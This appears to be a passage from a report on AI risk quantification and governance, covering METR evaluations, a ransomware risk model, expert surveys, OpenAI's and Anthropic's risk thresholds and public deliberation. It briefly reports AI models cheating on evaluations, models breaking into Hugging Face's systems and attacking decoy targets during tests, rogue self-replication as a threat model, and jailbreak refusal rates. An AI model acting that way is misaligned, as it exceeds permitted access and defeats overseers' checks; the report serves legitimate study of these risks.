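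METR can apply any of these rules only to cheating it detects. OpenAI gave it access to the model's unedited reasoning, which presumably helped it detect cheating. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post.

Inferring danger from a time horizon requires a further judgement. In an earlier evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk improvement for two dangers, the automation of AI research and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and operates outside human control. METR also relied on OpenAI having made no major changes to how it built and trained the model. No experiment shows what time horizon a model would need to pose either danger. But even the top of the range was under six hours, and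 automating research would presumably involve projects that last for weeks, so a rough measurement was good enough. The three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are too far apart for the same argument to work.

### A risk model for ransomware

Researchers led by SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, have tried to quantify all the steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-stage method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. One is ransomware against small companies, in which criminals break into a company's computers, copy and encrypt its files, and demand money both for unlocking the files and for not publishing them.

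The researchers first chose which attacks to model. They combined types of attacker, target and method into about 560 possibilities, then kept nine that seemed realistic and in which they expected AI to help the attacker. They mostly chose attacks that had been common in the past, and acknowledge that this could miss attacks that only AI makes possible.

The second stage is to break the attack into parts. The expected loss in a year is

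number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

For example, if 100 criminal groups each made 20 attempts a year, 5 percent of the attempts succeeded, and each success cost the victim $200,000, the expected loss would be $20 million a year. The researchers further split the chance of success into the chances of completing each step the attack requires.

In the third stage they estimate each part for a world without useful AI. They put the chance that the attackers get their software to run on the victim's computers at 50 percent (with a range from 20 to 90), the chance of gaining administrator privileges at 70 percent (25 to 90), and the chance of collecting the files at 90 percent (75 to 95). They warn that the source material for all three estimates is weak, because criminals do not publish their failures and companies often conceal attacks.

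To test whether an outside reviewer would notice bad estimates, the researchers falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities and sent the whole set to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. They had changed the first from 50 to 85 percent, for example, and he suggested 60. The test is weak because it involved only one expert, and he knew that some figures might be false. It also shows only that he broadly agreed with the researchers, and he and they could all be wrong.

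The fourth stage is to find a test that could show how much AI helps. The researchers used two sets of 40 tasks. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Neither set tests whether a model can trick an employee into giving away a password, although many attacks begin that way.

In the fifth stage, experts translate test results into changes in risk. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine took part. Each had to imagine a model that could do tasks up to a certain difficulty but nothing harder, and estimate the chance that attackers with such a model would succeed at a given step. Each expert faced 50 questions, covering ten parts at five levels of difficulty, in two rounds. The answers varied most for quantities such as the number of attackers. One expert apparently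 overlooked the figure for a world without AI and gave one three times lower. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

In the last stage, a computer combines the experts' answers. It picks an expert at random, draws a value for each part from the range that expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of possible yearly losses.

Because experts' time is scarce, the researchers also used an AI model to simulate five cybersecurity experts. For the ransomware attack, its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimate of how much AI increases the total risk was in some cases more than ten times the AI model's. The human experts assessed only this attack, so the other eight risk models depend on the simulated experts' figures,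 which one specialist checked.

In the models, the AI of late 2025 increased the risk from seven of the nine attacks. It reduced the risk from state espionage and from ransomware against large companies, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the researchers had used for the world without AI. The method calculates the average of a quantity as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest)/6. Suppose the best guess without AI is 1 and the range is 0.5 to 10. The high upper end raises the average to about 2.4. If a simulated expert then raises the best guess to 1.1 but narrows the range to 0.8 to 1.5, the average falls to about 1.1. AI would appear to have halved the danger, even though the expert's best guess was that it slightly increased it.

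The models also leave out any link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks would probably attract more criminals. This is the same mistake as in the earlier stadium example, where multiplying averages left out half the expected deaths.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions for now, but they hope that publishing them will help experts see exactly where they disagree. The method can also produce testable predictions. One of the models predicts a substantial rise in the number of ransomware attacks per attacker once AI can do all the BountyBench tasks, and Murray and colleagues think security firms would notice a rise that large. If the rise didn't happen, they would have to revise the model. A report that said only that AI "significantly" increases the danger would be much harder to prove wrong.

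### What 272 experts believed

Many dangers from AI cannot be broken into steps as easily as a ransomware attack, so researchers often ask experts about the outcome directly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, from loss of privacy to weapons. They used the Delphi method, an anonymous form of expert elicitation, in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

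Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm that a risk might cause within five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts. The table gives the average chance of catastrophic harm for four of the risks they rated most severe.

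| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe AI | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. With those safeguards, five remained above 10 percent, and all 24 still had at least a 5 percent chance.

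These figures are less dramatic than they sound because of how the study defined a catastrophe. An outcome qualified if it killed more than 1 million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to something like democracy. US government agencies commonly value preventing one death at around $10 million. By that standard, a million deaths would be as bad as a loss of $10 trillion, which is 100 times the financial threshold. Estimates of the damage from all cybercrime already run to hundreds of billions of dollars, so an expert could expect AI to cause a "catastrophe" through cyberattacks without expecting anyone to die. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind.

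It would also be wrong to add the risks together. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. If all 18 described the same event, it would be 10 percent. The categories overlap, since an AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong to either of the first two rows in the table. The study included no question about the combined chance.

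The ranking is not very firm either. The five risks with the highest average severity scored between 3.44 and 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity.

The study gives an interval of 16.9 to 26.4 percent for the first risk in the table. This shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but such experts could all be too worried or too calm. Only 20 percent of the people the researchers invited directly or through colleagues took part, and those who were already worried may have been more likely to accept. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and specialists may worry more than others about their own subject. The experts also had to decide for themselves which safeguards counted as "pragmatic". Saeri and colleagues describe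 the figures as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

They compare their results with forecasting tournaments, whose participants estimated a 0.01 to 0.35 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. Some of the gap between the two must come from definitions, since at least one tournament counted only events that would kill 800 million people or more. Some may come from the participants, because specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Nobody can tell how much each contributes without asking both groups the same question.

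### Whether to put a number on extinction

In a 2022 exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3 percent among specialists and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

In July 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in an essay that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. A probability can be based on past cases, as with house fires, or on a well-tested theory, as when astronomers calculate the path of an asteroid. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI has neither basis, because no past cases are similar enough and no theory would yield a figure. That leaves personal judgement, which they consider no more than a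 feeling expressed as a number.

They also deny that a good forecasting record solves the problem, because the usual scoring methods hardly penalise mistakes about very unlikely events. A common method scores each forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome. Suppose an event has a 1 in a million chance and a forecaster says 1 percent. On average, her score is worse by about 0.01², or 0.0001, than if she had given the true chance. If she says 60 percent when the true chance is 50 percent, her score is worse by 0.1², or 0.01, which is a hundred times as much. She could therefore overestimate the chance of rare disasters ten-thousandfold and still have an excellent record.

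Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to address the danger through policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development that only a high estimate of that risk could justify. In their view, a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

Defenders of such probabilities reply that people cannot avoid using them. Even a government that declines to restrict AI is acting as if the danger were small enough to accept. The blogger Scott Alexander had argued earlier in 2024 that a probability is useful even when no past cases support it, for much the same reasons that Ezell and colleagues gave in the dispute over bioterrorism. By the rule for the bomb threat, if extinction would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary restriction, and the restriction would certainly prevent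 it, the government should restrict AI when the chance of extinction is above about 1 percent. Of the two estimates, only the specialists' would then favour the restriction. If extinction would be 1,000 times as bad, the superforecasters' estimate would favour it too. Many people would say extinction is far worse than that, but probably no restriction would be certain to work.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that they are putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom, not relying on a hidden estimate. This principle is reasonable, but it is a value judgement about which mistake is worse. Someone who thinks extinction incomparably worse than lost freedom will put the burden on the developers. The two sides could therefore disagree about policy even if they agreed that the probabilities were worthless.

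The forecasts for the biology trial support both sides to some extent. Specialists and superforecasters were badly wrong about an experiment that would last only eight weeks, which is a reason to distrust what they say about 2100. But we know they were wrong because they gave figures and the researchers published the result. Both groups had made the opposite mistake in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise, underestimating how fast AI would improve. It may be easy to underestimate what a model can do in a test and overestimate what an inexperienced person can do with it, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

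A number can mislead when people repeat it without its definition. "A more than 10 percent chance of catastrophe" will suggest mass death to most readers, even if the experts were thinking of financial losses. The reactor study's one in five billion misled people in the other direction. Refusing to give a number would not have helped a minister in either case, because she would still have had to decide how much to spend. She would learn more from separate figures for each step, with their ranges and a note of which ones had been measured. She could then see, for example, that her decision depended mostly on a guess about how many people would try to make a virus.

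For a danger such as human extinction, there may be no figures worth giving for most of the steps. A government could still compare policies by working out how likely extinction would have to be for each one to be worthwhile. This needs estimates of costs and benefits, which are also uncertain, but nobody has to claim to know the chance of extinction.

Leaving out the numbers can also hide guesses that experts could criticise. Murray and colleagues point out that leading AI companies mostly set thresholds for how well their models perform in tests, and do not estimate the resulting risk. A company that requires stronger safeguards once a model passes a certain test has made some assumption about how many people would misuse the model and how much harm they would do. If the company never writes that assumption down, outsiders cannot judge whether it is too high or too low.

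## Who decides how much AI risk is acceptable

The companies that build the most capable AI models write their own risk thresholds, test their own models and decide what to do if a model crosses a threshold. A risk threshold is a level of risk or capability, set in advance, at which a developer must add stronger safeguards or stop. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both had to apply their thresholds to models they considered dangerous.

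### How a threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of the three kinds of capability the company tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level could significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development as well. The company must halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough for the Critical level.

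OpenAI's framework sets a threshold for a danger only if it meets five criteria. It must be possible to describe how AI would lead to the harm and to measure the relevant capability with tests. The harm must also be severe, be impossible without advanced AI, and be immediate or irreversible. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's 2025 law on advanced AI sets a much lower bar for a catastrophe, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the worst dangers get the most attention, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms.

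Requiring that tests can measure a capability brings the framework close to security scientism, because a danger that nobody can test for gets no threshold, however bad it might be. In 2025 OpenAI listed nuclear weapons for further research, partly because nobody can fully study them without access to classified information. It also dropped persuasion, which includes political manipulation, from the framework, saying that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of its dangers need society-wide solutions. The harm from an election won through AI-written propaganda, for example, would be hard to express in deaths or dollars. OpenAI still prohibits such uses of its products.

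OpenAI sets pass marks for the tests beforehand, but passing a test does not settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which considers all the evidence and can ask for more. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July divides the work differently.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
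|---|---|---|
| Who approves changes to the policy? | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Who judges the risk? | The Safety Advisory Group, which makes a recommendation | Internal experts, who draft a risk report |
| Who decides what to do? | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
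| Who else has a say? | The board can reverse the decision | The board and the trust must approve if the case depends heavily on the risks from competitors |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, helps choose the company's directors. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive has a central part in deciding how much risk to accept. OpenAI's chief executive, or a delegate, also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can act without waiting for their advice. An adviser who recommends a costly delay could therefore lose her place a few months later. Both companies let employees report breaches of the policy, which gives staff some protection against an executive who ignores it.

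### OpenAI releases a Critical model

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

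The company was already dealing with an accident from July, when other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI stopped some training of its newest models for two weeks and held its largest planned run until 28 August. The break-in seems to have prompted the two-week pause more than the threshold did. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to research and estimates that the new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

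OpenAI announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra had crossed the threshold. Astra had a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI wrote a second test with 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

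This is better evidence than most test scores, since an attack on a browser either works or doesn't. But OpenAI still had to decide whether a few successes showed that Astra could do the same to "many" critical systems, and it decided that they did. If this was a mistake, it was the safer one, because it led to stronger safeguards.

In the same announcement OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, and it released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. At first OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities, and it planned to extend access to more defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work,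 including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI had tested whether Astra could be tricked into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, somebody who tried ten times would have a nearly three in five chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance may be far lower, because OpenAI also uses separate programs to detect misuse and is stricter with suspicious accounts. In other tests, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and placed decoy targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the decoys in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did.

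Neither result shows how much risk remains or whether it is acceptable. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but doesn't quantify this. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not state how sure it needed to be.

It is also hard to tell whether the rule about halting development had any effect. OpenAI announced that Astra had crossed the threshold only when it could also announce that the safeguards were sufficient, so there was no period in which the rule publicly required a halt. Perhaps the company delayed parts of its work in August because it expected to cross the threshold, in which case the rule worked as intended. Outsiders cannot check this, because OpenAI itself judged both whether Astra had crossed the threshold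 and whether the safeguards were sufficient. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

When OpenAI limited access, it also decided on behalf of other organizations which ones to protect first. A bank whose security staff can use Astra's full abilities may find its own weaknesses before criminals do, while a small hospital without access has to wait. Giving everyone access would help the hospital, but also the criminals.

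### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, contained a stronger promise than OpenAI's framework. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, safety researchers disagreed about whether the pledge had ever been unconditional. One argued that it plainly was in the old text, and that making it depend on other companies was a massive change.

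Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that the public faces the combined risk from all developers. Suppose two companies each add a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe. If the more careful one pauses, the total falls from about 2 percent to 1 percent. But the other company might then become more reckless, or lose the benefit of its rival's safety research. If its risk rose to 2.5 percent as a result, the pause would have made everyone less safe. This could happen, but Anthropic hasn't shown that the effect would be that large. If the other company's risk rose only to 1.5 percent, the pause would still have helped.

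In the July version of its policy, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, meaning one that could automate AI research or dramatically speed up AI progress, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. A third situation seems at least as likely, in which Anthropic is level with several rivals and one of them is careless. Anthropic promises no delay in that case, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in situations beyond the first two. OpenAI's two-week pause suggests that a developer can slow down, at least briefly, without waiting for its competitors.

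In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety, for Claude Mythos 5 and a related model. The company reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. These statements are compatible because the threshold concerns models that can replace the rare experts a team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a weapon as destructive as Covid-19. Anthropic has in mind a team that has millions of dollars and includes recent PhD graduates, and experts who number a few hundred worldwide. A model that halved the team's working time would help it significantly, but would not cross the threshold if the team still had to recruit one of those experts.

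But Anthropic had reworded this threshold on 26 May, two weeks before it published the system card. In March 2025 it had introduced a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Significant help to well-resourced attackers looks much closer to crossing that earlier threshold than the new one, although the earlier one was about states. Anthropic (2026) said the new wording better fitted the threat it was worried about. That may be true, since experience with real models can show that a definition is badly drawn. The change would also be convenient for a company about to release a powerful model. Anthropic could have addressed suspicion about its motives by publishing its judgement of Mythos 5 under both wordings.

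The verdict mattered less than it would have under the old policy. If a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic's own plan in the July version is to extend its existing protections to more uses and advise policymakers on detecting such weapons. The table of industry-wide recommendations includes much stronger security, which Anthropic does not promise to achieve alone.

The threshold for automated AI research has been harder still to define. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version, it admitted that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It has since revised the definition more than once. Under the July version, a model crosses the threshold only if the rate of AI progress doubles and AI's own contribution plausibly explains much of that doubling. If progress would have halved without AI doing research,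 but instead holds steady, the model has not crossed the threshold, even though AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would have been. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should catch runaway acceleration.

### Critics of the technologists

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, think the companies should not be making these decisions at all. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that technologists now decide how much AI risk is acceptable because governments have never agreed on a level. They are especially worried about military uses, where they think talk of an arms race with China has weakened long-established safety standards.

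They contrast this with the view of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with estimating the risk. Elected governments then have to weigh different kinds of harm. If one person is disabled for a year, or 365 people for a day each, the total number of days lost is the same, but many people think the first is worse. Starr thought autocracies and armies tended to count only the total, while democracies also considered how much each person suffered.

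The nuclear comparison supports the critics' principle better than it supports their account of the history. As an example of a threshold, Khlaaf and Myers West give Starr's proposal to limit deaths from nuclear power to 100 a year per million people, about the risk that people accept in everyday life. In the United States today, that limit would allow about 34,000 deaths a year. Starr was an engineer, and it is hard to imagine voters knowingly accepting his number. The agency behind the 1975 reactor study also promoted nuclear power, just as OpenAI both assesses its models and sells them.

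Nuclear regulation later became more public. In 1986, after consulting the public, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that reactor accidents should raise the risk of sudden accidental death for people near a plant by no more than 0.1 percent. Critics could dispute that figure and Congress could question the commissioners about it, but there is no equivalent figure for AI.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in _What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?_, describe the fear of AI as a moral panic, in which public outrage far exceeds the actual harm. Politicians and newspapers usually start such panics about a group of outsiders, but here the heads of AI companies spread alarm about their own products. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the alarm benefits these companies. Warning that a product might destroy civilisation makes it seem powerful, which attracts investors, and expensive licensing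 rules could keep out smaller competitors. The alarm also gives industry insiders more authority than public deliberation, so that decisions about energy, data centres and working conditions come to look like engineering problems.

As with Bigo's security professionals, a motive to exaggerate does not prove exaggeration. Calling something a moral panic requires knowing how large the harm is, and nobody knows that for the worst dangers from AI. Luccioni and LaCroix also object that OpenAI's security failures in the Hugging Face break-in came to look like unpredictable behaviour by its models. Yet much of OpenAI's August account concerns ordinary security, such as isolating programs from the internet and removing vulnerable shared services. The marketing explanation also would not lead one to expect Anthropic's announcement that Mythos 5 had *not* crossed its threshold, although Anthropic would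 also have had an interest in avoiding stricter rules.

The two criticisms also support different policies. If the main problem is loose standards, governments should demand stronger proof of safety from developers. If it is exaggerated alarm, special rules for the most advanced models could make matters worse by protecting the largest companies.

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the people who produce much of the knowledge about AI's dangers. They describe a community that grew out of research on human extinction and out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Its members meet on the same web forums, take part in forecasting and prize competitions, and go on to jobs in companies and government. Their moral convictions and claims to knowledge support each other. Someone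 who believes extinction is the most important problem is more likely to join the field, and the field supplies many of the experts whom governments consult.

This may explain why these experts pay more attention to extinction than to problems like biased hiring software. It also means that agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the same view independently. But it can't show that they are wrong about what a model can do, since Astra's attack on the browser would have worked no matter who had designed the test.

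### What the developers reply

Developers can answer, first, that nobody else has the access needed to judge their models. They can read a model's reasoning, remove its safeguards for a test and stop a training run within minutes. When OpenAI's new monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alarm, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is false before they are expected to pause the activity, and no parliament could act that quickly. This is an argument for letting developers operate the controls. It doesn't show that they should also decide how much risk the public must accept, just as flying an aircraft doesn't entitle a pilot to set the safety rules for airlines.

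Their second reply is that delay can also do harm. If OpenAI had kept Astra unreleased for a year, companies would have had to wait for its help in finding flaws in their software, and another developer might have released a similar model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer does this, provided it announces the change, judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions could slow a race to the bottom, but companies might still lower their standards a little each time a competitor does.

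Several developers have also asked for outsiders to decide. Anthropic wrote in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers must prove their systems safe and whether their arguments are adequate. Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation in September 2026. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to accepting them, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

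These requests count against the charge that the companies simply want to keep the decision for themselves, but how much they count depends on what the outsiders could do. Under Anthropic's July policy, external reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and can publish their disagreements, but they cannot block a release. The policy requires a full external review only if Anthropic has a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and has removed important information from the public report, though the trust can also ask for one. Reviewers who can only publish may still have influence, because releasing a model after a bad review would embarrass the company. They would have less influence if the company could choose a friendlier reviewer next time. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this by letting the trust veto the choice of reviewer.

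### What governments can do

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. OpenAI released Astra a month after these powers took effect and didn't need the Commission's permission to do so.

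Developers that sign the EU's code of practice write their own safety frameworks and set their own criteria for acceptable risk, which officials can then challenge. OpenAI (2026) explained in May how its practices fit the code and California's law, with its Preparedness Framework still as the basis. GovAI notes that company policies like this were a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. So the law now includes the companies' idea of a threshold and leaves them much of their freedom to decide where it should be.

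Illinois has passed a law that requires audits. An audit can check whether a company followed its own policy, for example by running the tests it promised and sending the results to the right people. It can also check whether the policy allows too much risk. Anthropic already commissions a review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its policy. A company could pass that kind of audit with a policy that permitted almost anything. The audit would still make it harder for the company to abandon the policy quietly, which is useful if the policy is good.

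On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger, but no legal penalty. It also leaves the companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

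Britain's government influences which dangers its experts study. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and announced that the institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute tests models before release by agreement with the companies, and cannot stop a release. Elected ministers made this change in public, so voters who care about bias know who is responsible, and the change doesn't fit the claim that technologists have taken over. A critic might still call the new name securitisation, since it ties AI more closely to national security.

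### Whether the choice has left politics

Political argument over AI risk seems to have continued in 2026. Employees of AI companies signed petitions. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, and New York's city council held a hearing in October where company representatives and former employees testified. The heads of the companies also disagreed. Altman supported Amodei's call to slow development, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. President Trump rejected new guardrails, saying that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president.

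On one reading, this refutes the claim that expert assessment takes AI out of politics, because politicians and the public argued more after experts said that the models were dangerous. Critics could use the companies' own disclosures. A senator can ask why OpenAI released a model that it had classed as Critical. He could not have asked that if the company had set no thresholds or had kept the result secret.

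Luccioni and LaCroix provide further evidence for this reading, although it weakens their own argument. They claim that alarm about AI turns decisions about energy and infrastructure into engineering matters. But they also report that opposition to data centres has become one of the most bipartisan issues in the November 2026 US elections, that most Americans in recent polls oppose building more, and that places from San Francisco to Thailand have temporarily halted construction. Warnings of catastrophe may have distracted some people, but they have not prevented the dispute over energy and infrastructure.

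The other reading focuses on particular decisions. Nobody outside OpenAI had a vote on releasing Astra, and it is not clear that public argument in those 27 days could have changed the result. Once the company announced that the safeguards were sufficient, objectors had to show that they were not, which would have required access to the model. A citizen who accepted every test result but thought no company should sell such a model had nowhere to take that objection. Most of the hearings and petitions came later, and the accord that followed left such decisions with the companies.

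Both readings can be right because they concern different choices. The speed and direction of AI development became a prominent political issue in 2026. Companies still made the decisions about individual models, though the EU can now intervene afterwards. The standards set out earlier for depoliticisation also require evidence that an assessment moved these decisions out of politics. They were never in politics, since companies have always released software without asking a parliament. The thresholds may even have made the decisions easier to dispute by requiring companies to give reasons.

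When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it relied on an argument about competition, not a calculation that the danger was small. If rivals will go ahead anyway, stopping seems pointless, and a company that accepts this has little choice left to discuss. In Hay's terms, the argument moves the issue into the realm of necessity. A government could make it a matter of choice again, at least within its own borders, by binding all the companies at once. Trump's reply to the calls for restraint shows that whether to do so is also a political choice, and he made it without claiming that any risk assessment required it.

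## Procedures for combining expert assessment with public decision

A president who rejects limits on AI without consulting a risk assessment keeps the decision political but may misjudge the danger. Since the early 1980s, official committees and academics have proposed ways for governments to use experts' knowledge without letting the experts decide. The proposals differ in who takes part, at what stage, and what participants may change.

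### From a split to a cycle

Around 1980, critics accused US regulators of adjusting the science on cancer-causing chemicals to suit decisions they had already made. At Congress's request, a committee of the National Research Council studied the problem and published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* in 1983. The report separated risk assessment from risk management. In risk assessment, scientists identify a hazard, estimate how harm rises with the dose and what dose people receive, and combine the results into a description of the risk. In risk management, officials weigh that description against costs, legal duties and public values, and decide what to do. The committee wanted agencies to publish a written assessment before deciding, which would make it harder for officials to rewrite the science afterwards.

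The committee proposed a less complete separation than people often remember. It rejected moving all assessment into a separate central body, and it listed dozens of points at which assessors had to choose between defensible assumptions, such as whether to count benign tumours. Agencies were to make these choices in advance, in written guidelines, so that nobody could pick whichever assumption suited a particular chemical.

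This protects well against cheating, but the public's values come in late. In the budget example, rural members of parliament could argue about the money only after the civil protection agency had reported. By then the agency would have counted deaths and left out the weeks that remote farms might spend without power.

*Understanding Risk* (1996), by another committee of the council, argued that even a technically sound assessment is of little use if it answers the wrong question. It recommended alternating between analysis and deliberation. Officials and the people affected first discuss what the problem is and which harms matter. Analysts then estimate those harms, and the group discusses the results and can ask for more analysis. Participants can change which harms the analysts count and which options they compare, but they cannot change facts such as a transformer's failure rate by voting.

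Under this procedure, rural members could ask the agency at the start to estimate how many homes would lose power for more than three days. City members might then ask what would happen if hospitals lost power during an epidemic, and the agency would work that out too. No estimate can show whether the state owes the rural districts something for years of neglect, but the agency could report how long each district had waited for repairs, and parliament could debate that.

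The National Academies committee that reviewed homeland security in 2010 agreed that analysts do better work when they talk to people with a stake in the analysis, but warned that those people might distort it. A port that wants a grant, for example, has a reason to push for a higher threat estimate. Analysts can guard against this by publishing results under both their own assumptions and the port's.

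A second, practical difficulty is that people can hardly alternate between discussion and analysis if each new question requires a new contract. The committee found that the Department of Homeland Security relied heavily on contractors, and that some of its models were proprietary or needed a contractor to run them. The committee wanted decision makers to be able to try out "what-if" questions themselves.

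### Who reviews the evidence

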